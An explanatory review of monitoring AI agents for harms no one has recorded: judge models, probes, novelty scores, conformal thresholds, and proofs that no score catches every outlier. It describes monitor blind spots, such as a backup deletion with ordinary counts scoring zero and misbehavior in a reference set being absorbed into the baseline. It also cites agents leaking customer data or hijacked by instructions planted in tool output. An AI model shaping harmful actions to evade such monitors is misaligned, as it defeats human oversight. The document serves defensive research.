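# Detecting dangerous AI agent behavior without prior examples

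## What it means to detect danger without prior examples

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code, searching databases or sending mail. The standard safeguard is a monitor, which is any system that reads an agent's actions, or the internal numbers of the model behind it, and flags some sessions for attention. The usual way to build one is to train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless sessions. This works for kinds of harm that somebody has recorded, but an agent may do damage of a kind that has no recorded examples. Researchers have several ways of trying to catch such actions, many of which come from older work on computer intrusion, fraud and image recognition.

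### Agents, trajectories and monitors

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments (for a mail tool, the recipient and the message). The tool's output is added to the conversation, and the loop repeats. The full record of a session, called its trajectory, contains the instructions, any visible reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) defines a trajectory more narrowly, as a sequence of steps, each consisting of a tool name, its arguments and the output.

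*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives an example of an agent leaking customer data. A user asks the agent to summarize customer feedback and send the summary to colleagues. The agent looks up customer records in the company's database, reads customers' emails, which contain personal details, and saves the data to a working file. It then sends the summary through an external email service, and the email includes the raw customer data. Each step is ordinary office work, and the leak results from the sequence, so a monitor that checked each step separately would probably pass them all.

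Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment gives this qualified support. They tested monitors on 72 recorded sessions, 38 of which ended in a violation. One monitor was a judge model, a language model prompted to say whether an action is harmful. Seeing one step at a time, it caught 52.6% of the violations and also flagged 38.2% of the safe sessions. Another monitor kept track, throughout each session, of the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. It caught 94.7% of the violations and flagged 11.8% of the safe sessions. However, Dhodapkar and Pishori labeled the sessions with much the same rules that this second monitor uses, which gives it an advantage over the judge.

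### Three grades of "no prior examples"

The phrase "no prior examples" covers cases of very different difficulty. The easiest is a new variant of a known harm. For example, a detector trained on sessions in which agents leaked customer data by email may have to catch an agent that leaks it by pushing a file to a public code repository. The harm is the same, but the method is new. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. It is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that was trained on photographs of dogs on grass and is then given one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.

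A classifier trained only on dogs and cats cannot correctly label a fox, however well it handles unusual pictures of dogs and cats, because "fox" is not one of its labels. This is called semantic shift, and new kinds of harm are examples of it. Some of these harms can be described before they happen. A hospital, for instance, can write down that an agent must never change a prescription without a doctor's approval before any agent has done so. Other harms have neither a description nor an example. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, make the same distinction for classifiers in general, between classes that lack training samples but come with some description and classes about which the classifier's builders have no information.

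Geng and colleagues, like many others, label these classes in the style of Donald Rumsfeld's "known knowns", but the meanings of such labels vary between papers. Geng and colleagues use "known unknowns" for labeled examples of things the classifier should reject. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term to mean that a model allows for classes beyond those in its training set. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses it for behaviors that people anticipate but do not yet fully understand. Plain descriptions such as "a new variant", "a described harm" and "an undescribed harm" are less likely to be misread.

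Very few safety benchmarks test for harms that nobody has described. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* counts 33 benchmarks for anticipated but poorly understood behaviors and two for behaviors that nobody foresaw. Listing more harms cannot close this gap. Pramod and colleagues point out that the full set of harmful intentions is unknowable in advance, so every written safety specification is incomplete, and benchmark results probably overstate how safe a system is.

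The borders between the grades also depend on who draws them. One person might call a leak through a code repository a variant of a leak by email, while another might call it a new kind of harm. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) used a fixed list of 538 kinds of failure to classify failures in real coding sessions from public software projects. It counted a failure as "unseen" if its category had not yet turned up, so a shorter list would have made fewer failures new. The alternative is to compare each failure with earlier ones and call it new if it is not similar enough, but as the required similarity approaches its maximum, practically every failure counts as new. So a claim that a detector catches "unseen harms" means little unless we know how narrowly each kind of harm was defined.

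The families of methods roughly match the grades. Monitors trained on known harms address new variants, as do probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). Either might also detect new kinds of harm if different harms leave some common trace. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a trace exists. It found that in guard models, which are built to screen text for safety, harmful content and unsafe tool use follow nearly orthogonal internal directions, and neither was a reliable proxy for the other.

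Judge models suit harms that have already been described, since they need only a description. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for surfacing odd agent behavior for human review, cautions against assuming that judges will catch categories they have not been primed to recognize. However, the range of harms a judge can catch depends partly on how its instructions are worded. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, checks whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Because this criterion does not specify a particular harm, it could in principle cover some that nobody has thought of.

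Novelty detection is the family of methods aimed at harm that no one has described. It needs no information about harm, only a reference set (the record of ordinary behavior) and a novelty score, which measures how far a new session lies from that record. An open-set classifier sits in between. It sorts sessions into known classes, which may include known harms, but can also answer "none of these". Novelty scores can be computed from activations as well as from tool calls or text, so reading a model's internals does not by itself place a detector in any one grade. None of these novelty-based methods measures harm directly, because being unlike anything on record is not the same as being dangerous.

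### Four terms that people swap

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to clarify the vocabulary in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Anomaly detection flags whatever departs from a predefined normality, and treats everything normal as a single class. Novelty detection flags whatever fits no category in the training data, usually without presuming that it is bad. Open-set recognition does this too, but must also classify familiar cases correctly. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs from a different distribution than the training data. This mostly means new classes, so for classifiers the task is nearly the same as open-set recognition.

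Not everyone uses the terms this strictly. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies treat them as interchangeable, but it distinguishes them differently: among horses, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the new breed would hardly count as a novelty, because it is still a horse. For agents, it is enough to define novelty detection as flagging sessions unlike the reference set, without any examples of the behavior being sought.

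### New situations, new actions, new consequences

Even then, "new" can refer to a session's situation, its actions or its outcome. The situation is new when a user makes a request that nobody has made before, or when the company has just installed a different calendar tool. The actions are new when an agent solves a routine problem with a script where earlier agents clicked through forms. In the customer-feedback session, the request and each action were routine, so if the company had never suffered a leak before, only the outcome was new. That outcome happened largely outside the trajectory, which ends with a sent email.

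*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem by distinguishing novelty in the world, novelty in what a system can observe and novelty that the system itself registers. Something is new in the world, or in what the system can observe, if it differs from everything in past experience by more than a threshold. The system registers an input as new if it cannot match the input to any of its internal states, or if it assigns the input to a special state for new inputs. The framework separately defines regret as how much worse an action turned out than the best available one. Boult and colleagues stress that regret can be measured only after the fact, because nobody can know the risk of something while it is unknown.

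Three kinds of novelty matter for monitors. "Imperceptible" novelty is new in the world but looks familiar in the record. A monitor that reads only tool names would encounter this whenever an agent used its usual mail tool to write to a stranger. "Faux" novelty looks new in the record but is not new in the world, and renaming a tool would be enough to produce it. "Managed" novelty is real but does almost no harm.

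Boult and colleagues show that novel conditions do not always hurt performance. They used CartPole, a toy problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They changed the physics but not the controller, and every changed world was new by their measure of dissimilarity. To their surprise, reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of the push did not affect the controller's performance. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt it.

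### Four measures

The quality of a detector depends on how well it separates dangerous sessions from safe ones. The counts below are calculated from rates that Abbasi and colleagues report for one of their detectors, a simple statistical model that uses how often an agent called each tool and features such as session length. In the dangerous sessions, instructions planted in a tool's output had hijacked the agent.

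| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions | 641 | 190 | 831 |
| Harmless sessions | 158 | 667 | 825 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous sessions that the detector fails to flag (here 190 of 831, or 23%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags (158 of 825, or 19%). Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are dangerous (641 of 799, or 80%).

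The first three measures depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, but the fourth, AUROC, doesn't. AUROC is how often a detector gives a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one, across all possible pairs of the two. This detector does so in 87.9% of the 685,575 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.879. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.0.

Copying every harmless session until there are about 49 of each reduces hijacked sessions to only 2% of the pile. This doesn't change the share of pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is still 0.879. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate also stay the same. But there are now about 7,800 false alarms beside the same 641 true ones, so precision drops from 80% to 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each real one. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows the same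 effect with 20 cases, where reducing the positives from ten to five, with both error rates fixed, lowers precision from 0.60 to 0.33.

AUROC does not reflect how rare dangerous cases are, and published tests rarely account for this in another way. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sessions, presumably a far larger share than in real use. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

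A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which harmless sessions it is tested on. The detector in the table flagged 11.8% of plainly benign sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions meant to be difficult to tell from attacks. Miss rates also usually don't account for when the detector raises a flag. In a phishing session described by Pramod and colleagues, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and emails out the stolen passwords at message 68. Most scoring schemes would count a flag at message 71 as a catch, even though it would come too late to stop the theft.

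These numbers all depend on the data that produced them. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name from the detector in the table, to imitate a workplace where all the tools are new, its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. The first question is how often detectors fail like this when tools, tasks or kinds of harm change. The second is how much success depends on the representation, the form in which behavior reaches the detector. The same test suggests that it matters a lot, because a cruder model that had never used tool names kept its AUROC of 0.830, while the better one fell from 0.879 to 0.787. The third question is whether novelty is a good sign of danger. It matters most for novelty scores, and better engineering alone cannot answer it.

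## How novelty is scored and turned into an alarm

Most novelty detectors follow the same five steps. Engineers collect a reference set of ordinary sessions, choose features that describe each session in numbers, and pick a formula that turns those numbers into a novelty score. They then set a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm whenever a new session scores above it.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) expresses the idea behind the steps in terms of probability. If p(x) is the probability density of ordinary behavior at x, or roughly how common sessions like x are, then an anomaly is any x where p(x) is at or below some limit. Nobody knows p(x) for a real agent, so every scoring method is a way of estimating it, or at least of finding where it is low. This only works if ordinary behavior stays within a fairly small region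 of all possible behavior, which is plausible for an agent that books meeting rooms but less clear for a general coding agent, whose users may ask for almost anything.

### Choosing the features

A simple set of features could be the number of tool calls in a session and the number of write actions, which change or delete data. An embedding captures more information. It is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

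With too many features, almost every new session will be unlike anything in the reference set. If each feature can take ten values, two features give 100 combinations and ten features give ten billion. The units of each feature also affect a plain distance. Session length can run to tens of thousands of characters, so differences in length would far outweigh a difference of two write actions.

The choice of features also determines which context the detector takes into account. Forty tool calls are normal for moving a database but strange for checking a calendar. Ruff and colleagues call something that is odd only in its setting a "contextual anomaly". To catch one, the detector has to compare each session with others that had the same kind of task, which leaves fewer sessions for each comparison. Counts also leave out the order of events. A session that reads customer records and then emails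 a stranger has the same counts as one that sends the email first.

### Distance from the average

One of the simplest scores is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a session lies from the average ordinary session:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of features for the new session and μ is the average list in the reference set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to dividing each feature's difference from its average by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

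Suppose ordinary sessions average 10 tool calls (standard deviation 3) and 1 write action (standard deviation 0.5), and the two counts are uncorrelated. Three new sessions come in.

| Session | Tool calls | Writes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, harmless search through old files | 40 | 1 | √(10² + 0²) = 10 |
| A slightly long session with extra writes | 13 | 3 | √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 |
| A session whose single write deletes the only backup | 10 | 1 | √(0² + 0²) = 0 |

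The harmless search gets by far the highest score, and the disaster gets the lowest possible. Changing the formula would not help, because many ordinary sessions also have 10 calls and 1 write, and any formula that uses only those two numbers must give the disaster the same score as those sessions. A feature for "deletes the last copy of something" would separate the disaster from them, but somebody would have to think of that feature, which means describing the harm in advance.

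Correlation between features can change the distances considerably. If calls and writes had a correlation of 0.8, a session one standard deviation above average on both would have a distance of about 1.05. A session one standard deviation above average on calls and one below on writes would have a distance of about 3.2, because the two usually rise and fall together. Scoring each feature separately would miss this difference between the sessions.

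Ruff and colleagues point out that using this distance amounts to fitting a Gaussian distribution, the multi-dimensional bell curve, to the reference set. If the two features followed such a curve, a share exp(−d²/2) of ordinary sessions would lie beyond distance d. About 1% would lie beyond 3.03, and about one in 4,900 would lie at least as far out as the session with 13 calls and 3 writes. But counts of write actions are whole numbers that cannot fall below zero, so these shares could be badly wrong.

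The same formula works on the features inside a neural network. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes an average for each class the classifier knows and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest average. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves on this by first scaling each feature vector to length one, and *MahaVar* (2026) builds on that scaled version. All three treat the features of each class as a single bell-shaped cloud.

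### Distance from the neighbors

An agent that does two very different jobs may have no typical session. If half its sessions take 5 calls and half take 50, the average is 27.5. A session of 27 calls would then look ordinary by its Mahalanobis distance, even though nothing like it had happened before.

Nearest-neighbor scores avoid this, because they compare a session with individual reference sessions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each list of features to length one and uses the distance to the k-th closest reference example:

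r(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z is the scaled list for the new session, and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest scaled list in the reference set. The method doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. The scaling suits embeddings but would be a mistake with raw counts, because it would make a session with 40 calls and 4 writes identical to one with 10 calls and 1 write.

The number k sets how many similar past sessions it takes for a new session to count as ordinary. With k = 1, a single past copy of a session brings the distance down to zero, however bad that session was. With k = 50, it takes 50 copies to bring the distance to zero, but a harmless monthly task will also look strange for its first four years.

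Scoring novelty by plain distance works poorly when some kinds of ordinary behavior vary more than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 points in a tight cluster and two stray points. One stray lies just outside the tight cluster, closer to it than the points of the loose cluster are to each other. Any distance limit strict enough to flag this stray would also flag many or all of the points in the loose cluster. An agent that sends nearly identical reminders and also writes widely varied code would produce data of this shape, and a limit loose enough to accept the code could miss an odd reminder.

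Their solution, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors. The calculation has three steps:

1. The reachability distance from p to a neighbor o is the larger of two numbers: the actual distance between them, and the distance from o to its own k-th neighbor. This evens out random differences between points that are very close together.
2. The local density of p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbors.
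3. The local outlier factor of p is the average density of those neighbors divided by the density of p.

If the average reachability distance is 1 for the odd reminder and 0.2 for each of its neighbors, their densities are 1 and 5, so the odd reminder's factor is 5. In the coding cluster, the reachability distances might all be about 2. These sessions are farther apart than the odd reminder is from the other reminders. But each has about the same density as its neighbors, so their factors are close to 1. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside a fairly even cluster always score near 1.

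### Isolation, reconstruction and likelihood

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, uses no distances at all. It draws a small sample of the reference set, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values. It keeps splitting the parts until each point is alone, and it repeats this with many samples to build many trees. Points far from the rest tend to end up alone after a few splits, while points in a crowd need many. The score is

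s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(m))

where h(x) is the average number of splits on the way to x, m is the sample size, and c(m) is the number of splits to expect for a typical point. For a sample of 256, c(m) is about 10.2. A session that takes 3 splits scores 0.82, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points in a finite sample.

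The forest splits only at values within the range of the reference set, so its scores don't reflect how far beyond that range a value lies. If no reference session had more than 30 calls, a session with 40 calls and an otherwise identical one with 400 would follow the same path down every tree. The forest can score both as unusual, but it can't rank the one with 400 calls as more unusual.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Engineers train it on ordinary sessions to minimize the average squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the input and x̂ is the rebuilt version. A new session's novelty score is its squared error. Engineers hope that the network has only enough capacity for the patterns of ordinary behavior and so rebuilds anything else badly.

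An autoencoder may also reconstruct new behavior accurately. Suppose writes nearly always make up a tenth of an agent's calls, and a linear autoencoder compresses the call and write counts into one number. It learns that ratio. A session with 400 calls and 40 writes fits the ratio, so the reconstruction error is close to zero, even though the agent has never made nearly that many calls. The same session's Mahalanobis distance would be very large.

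A generative model can also supply the score, because it assigns a probability to each possible input. The novelty score is then −log p(x), so improbable sessions score high. For a sequence of tool calls, the model multiplies the probabilities of each call given the calls before it. If every call has a probability of one half, ten calls have a probability of about one in a thousand and forty have about one in a trillion, so long sessions look novel just because they are long. Dividing the score by the number of calls fixes this, but then a single bizarre call in a long session has little effect on the score.

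Ruff and colleagues report that normalizing flows, a type of generative model that can compute p(x) exactly, often give high likelihoods to anomalous images. One apparent reason is that low-level detail dominates the likelihood. Better models would not fix every such problem, because even a perfect density has proven limits.

None of these methods is reliably the best. Ruff and colleagues compared nine methods on handwritten digits altered in 15 ways and on photographs of factory products with defects. On digits with inverted stripes, a Gaussian model and an autoencoder both had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. On resized digits, the autoencoder scored 0.40 and the Gaussian model 0.075, which means that in more than 90% of pairs of one altered and one intact digit, the Gaussian model rated the altered digit as more normal. Reversing its scores would have raised its AUROC to 0.925, but nobody could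 know to do that without some resized digits to test it on.

The same difficulty affects the choice of settings, such as k or the size of an autoencoder's code. In a worked example on thyroid disease, Ruff and colleagues train a detector on patient records without labels, but then choose one of its settings by checking which value best separates nine labeled patients from the healthy ones. An undescribed harm has no labeled examples to use this way. Published results for "unsupervised" detectors may therefore somewhat overstate their performance, at least where the settings were chosen using labeled data.

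### Open-set classifiers

If the reference set has labels, such as "coding", "mail" and "scheduling", engineers can use it to train an open-set classifier. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran, 2026) defines such a system in two parts. A normal classifier estimates the probability of each known class, and a separate novelty score measures how unfamiliar the input is. If the novelty score is above a threshold, the system outputs "unknown". Otherwise, it outputs the most probable class.

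The easiest novelty score to compute is a classifier's lack of confidence. A neural classifier calculates a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. But logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A session that fits "coding" badly and the other classes even worse can therefore look like a confident case of coding. Flagging sessions as novel when their highest logit is low avoids this problem.

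Another approach is to measure an input's distance from the known classes. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, OpenMax, which finds the center of each class in the network's features and fits a curve to the distances of the training examples farthest from it. OpenMax then uses the curve to turn a new input's distance into a probability that the input is unknown. Because the curve depends on a few extreme examples, a single mislabeled one can largely determine its shape.

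GHOST, proposed by Rabinowitz and colleagues, instead records the mean and standard deviation of every feature for each class. For a new input, it adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from its mean for the predicted class, then divides that class's logit by the total. A low result marks the input as unknown. One bad training example shifts a mean much less than it shifts the edge of a class.

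The choice of scoring method matters more for some data than for others. Siwek and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize the odors of root diseases on acorns with an array of gas sensors, and withheld some diseases from training. Softmax confidence separated the withheld diseases from the known ones with an AUROC of only 0.57, close to guessing. OpenMax reached 0.93, and distance in the network's features reached 0.97. The readings were taken in closely spaced series from the same jars, so these results come from fewer independent samples than there were readings. On a second set of gas-sensor data, combining several classifiers did better on average than feature distance, but the difference was not statistically significant. For large image collections, Rabinowitz and colleagues describe softmax confidence as a good baseline and cite tests in which OpenMax did worse than some simple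 methods.

For an agent, "unknown" would mean a task or behavior outside the labeled classes. An open-set classifier could flag a scheduling agent that started mining cryptocurrency, but it would be unlikely to reject the session that deletes the backup, because that session looks like routine maintenance.

### Training on stand-in outliers

All the scoring methods above implicitly assume something about where outliers will turn up. Ruff and colleagues explain that several common methods treat outliers as equally likely anywhere among the possible inputs. Suppose a session can have 0 to 100 calls and 0 to 20 writes. That gives 2,121 combinations, so the assumption implies that only about one outlier in 2,100 will have exactly 10 calls and 1 write. It therefore treats disasters with ordinary counts like these as very rare, though nothing about agents makes them so.

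A technique called outlier exposure replaces this guess with data. Engineers collect a large set of examples from another source, label them all as outliers, and train the detector to separate them from the reference set. The training minimizes the sum of the average errors on the two sets. Ruff and colleagues mention stock photographs as stand-in outliers for image detectors and the English Wikipedia for text detectors. For an agent, engineers could use sessions from a different company, or ordinary sessions with the tool calls shuffled.

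Outlier exposure still requires no examples of the harm itself, and it can help a lot if real outliers resemble the stand-in outliers used in training. But they may not, and some of the stand-ins may be ordinary behavior. A detector trained on shuffled sessions will probably become good at noticing tool calls in an unusual order, but it learns nothing about harmful sessions whose calls come in the usual order. Outlier exposure therefore makes a detector somewhat more like monitors trained on known harms, with the same weakness when the next harm is of a different kind.

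### Setting the threshold

A score such as 4.1 triggers an alarm only if it exceeds a threshold, which has to be set without any examples of dangerous sessions. The usual method is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold from the reference set. For example, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the nearest-neighbor distance for every reference example and sets the threshold at the value that only a chosen share of those distances exceed.

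Conformal p-values make this exact. Engineers split the ordinary sessions into two parts and use one part to fit the score, for instance to compute the average and the covariance matrix. They score the n sessions in the other part and compare each new session with them:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate. The threshold is set on separate sessions because a scoring method usually fits the sessions it learned from better than new ones. Reusing those sessions would set the threshold too low and cause extra false alarms.

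With 999 reference scores and a rate of 1%, a session sets off an alarm if its p is 0.010 or less. If no reference session scores 10 or more, the long harmless search gets p = 1/1,000 and sets off an alarm. If four reference sessions score at least 4.1, the session with 13 calls and 3 writes gets p = 5/1,000 and also sets off an alarm. The session that deletes the backup scores 0, and every reference session scores at least that, so it gets p = 1,000/1,000 and sets off no alarm.

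If the new session comes from the same distribution as the reference sessions and is independent of them, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it lands in the top 1% and raises a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, and ties only make false alarms rarer. This holds for any scoring method and any distribution of the data.

The guarantee that false alarms stay at 1% covers only ordinary sessions, so it does not limit how many dangerous sessions the detector misses. A detector that scored every session at random would also keep false alarms to 1%, but it would miss 99% of dangerous sessions. The guarantee also holds only while ordinary behavior stays the same.

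The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the reference sets that engineers might have collected, but they have only one. With 999 reference scores, the true rate would typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%, and it would stay the same for as long as they kept that set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines this limit in detail and derives stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. Using them somewhat lowers the chance of catching real outliers.

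Scoring sessions against the same reference set also makes their p-values depend on each other. This matters when combining them, for instance to test whether an agent's sessions over the last month look odd as a whole. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new sessions as reference scores, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 20% of the time. They also provide a correction.

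### How many alarms are real

Even a threshold that works exactly as intended can produce mostly false alarms. Let s be the share of sessions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of all sessions, a share s(1 − m) are dangerous and flagged, and a share (1 − s)f are harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f]

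Suppose 10 sessions in a million are dangerous, and a detector catches 9 of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The other 999,990 sessions produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a thousand alarms is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 830 hours.

Catching the tenth dangerous session would hardly change this, because the false alarms come from the harmless sessions. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. With n held-out reference sessions, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold that low needs more than 111,000 of them. The dangerous sessions would also have to score higher than all or nearly all of those reference sessions.

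Engineers can control precision more directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds with conformal p-values, again on average over reference sets. The procedure flags r sessions out of N only if each has a p-value of at most r/N times the permitted share of false alarms. To flag ten sessions in a million and allow one alarm in ten to be false, each p-value must be at most one in a million. That takes about a million reference sessions, and each of the ten must score higher than all of them. With a smaller reference set, the procedure would probably flag nothing, even if some sessions were dangerous.

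Scoring every step instead of every session makes false alarms more likely. If each step of a harmless session has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, and these chances are independent, a session of 40 steps has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

Reviewers often have time for only a fixed number of alarms. Ruff and colleagues give the example of fraud analysts who can handle a limited number of cases a day, and suggest measuring precision among that number of top-scoring cases. The order of the alarms then matters more than the threshold. In the table of three sessions, a reviewer with time for one alarm would check the harmless search.

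### When the baseline is wrong

A conformal threshold depends on new ordinary sessions being like those in the reference set. Tamang and colleagues list several ways this can fail: the original sample may have been biased, the environment may change, or the same thing may appear in a different form. All of these are likely with agents. A company might collect its reference set from a pilot with a few keen employees, then give the agent to everyone, add new tools and replace the underlying model every few months.

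A fairly small change in an agent's ordinary behavior can cause many more false alarms. Suppose a new model version checks its work more carefully and makes 16 calls per session instead of 10, with everything else unchanged. If both features follow bell curves, a threshold that used to flag 1% of ordinary sessions now flags about 20%, even though the new version is no more dangerous and arguably less so. Renaming the tools can have a similar effect. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names from their detector, its false-alarm rate more than tripled.

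A new version of the agent can also make unusual sessions harder to detect. If the old version averaged 16 calls per session and the new one averages 10, a session of 16 calls is now unusual but still looks typical by the old baseline.

Engineers can collect a new reference set after each change, but this takes time. With only 50 sessions from the new version, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a detector with a 1% threshold can't raise any alarms. Until enough sessions have accumulated, engineers must choose between an outdated baseline and one that is too small. Nobody has checked the new sessions closely, either, so if the new version has a bad habit, it becomes part of the baseline for ordinary behavior.

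Bad behavior in the reference set distorts the score, because the average moves towards the bad sessions and the measured spread grows. In the earlier example, the session with 13 calls and 3 writes had a distance of 4.1. If sessions just like it made up 5% of the reference set, its distance would fall to about 2.95. That is just below 3.03, the cutoff for the outer 1% under a bell curve, so the session would no longer cause an alarm.

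Misbehavior in the reference data also distorts the threshold. If 20 of 999 reference scores come from the same misbehavior as the new case and are at least as high as its score, then p is at least 21/1,000, or 2.1%, and the case raises no alarm at a 1% threshold. The false-alarm rate also drops below its target, so someone who watched only false alarms would think the detector was doing well.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured the effect of outliers in the reference set on six image collections, with outliers making up 5% of the set. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate was 0.4%, and the detector would have caught almost twice as many outliers with a clean reference set. Deleting the 5% of reference examples with the highest scores raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%, because it also removed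 unusual images that were not outliers.

A better method was to have people label the 50 highest-scoring reference examples and remove only the real outliers. This caught 1.79 times as many outliers as using the contaminated set did, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Labeling 50 examples takes little work, but for agents, the reviewers would have to recognize harm, which is difficult if nobody has described it.

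The method also finds only bad behavior that scores high. Suppose the agent had deleted backups in 50 of 1,000 reference sessions, each time with 10 calls and 1 write. None of these sessions would have one of the 50 highest scores, so no reviewer would see them. They would also barely affect the threshold, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 1.05%, too small a change to notice.

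## What no novelty score can guarantee

Scarce or contaminated reference data explain only some of the failures of novelty scores. Even if engineers had a perfect reference set and knew exactly how probable every ordinary session was, any score they chose would be unable to catch some possible outliers. Researchers have proved several versions of this, each under assumptions that may not hold for agents.

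### No score catches every kind of outlier

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives one of the broadest results. It applies to any detector that computes one number for each session and compares it with a threshold, even if the detector uses perfect knowledge of P, the distribution of ordinary sessions. The only other condition is that different sessions sometimes get the same score. For any such detector, there is a distribution Q, different from P, whose sessions it flags exactly as often as ordinary ones at every threshold. Its AUROC on Q is therefore 0.5, the same as guessing.

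The proof constructs Q by making some of the ordinary sessions with a given score more common and others rarer, while keeping their total probability the same. This changes the distribution of sessions but not the distribution of scores, so no threshold on the score can distinguish Q from ordinary work. For example, if the score uses only the numbers of tool calls and writes, Q could match ordinary work except that every session with 10 calls and 1 write deletes a backup.

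Zhang and colleagues give an example with two independent features that follow bell curves. Here the features could be the numbers of calls and writes in a session, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Q is made from ordinary sessions by flipping the sign of the writes whenever one feature is above average and the other below. This leaves every session at the same distance from the average, so the Mahalanobis distance can't separate Q from ordinary work.

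Another score, which flags matching signs, can distinguish Q from ordinary work with an AUROC of 0.75 (counting ties as half), because the two features always have the same sign in Q but only half the time in ordinary work. However, it would not detect a thousandfold increase in every deviation from the average if the signs still matched half the time.

The theorem covers only detectors that judge one session at a time. Twenty ordinary sessions in a row would all have matching signs about one time in a million, so such a run would be strong evidence that something had changed. But someone would have to think of checking the signs, and this check could not catch a single disastrous session.

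So the theorem rules out a universal detector, but not a detector for a stated family of outliers. If engineers knew Q, the distribution of outliers, they could score each session by q(x)/p(x), which is how common it is among outliers relative to ordinary work. No other score catches more outliers at the same false-alarm rate.

### When outliers look like ordinary sessions

Even a detector that uses this ratio makes mistakes if an ordinary session and a dangerous one can leave the same record. Such overlap is hard to avoid with agents. For example, an agent may email a customer list to a contractor or to a thief who has taken over the contractor's account, and the two records could be identical.

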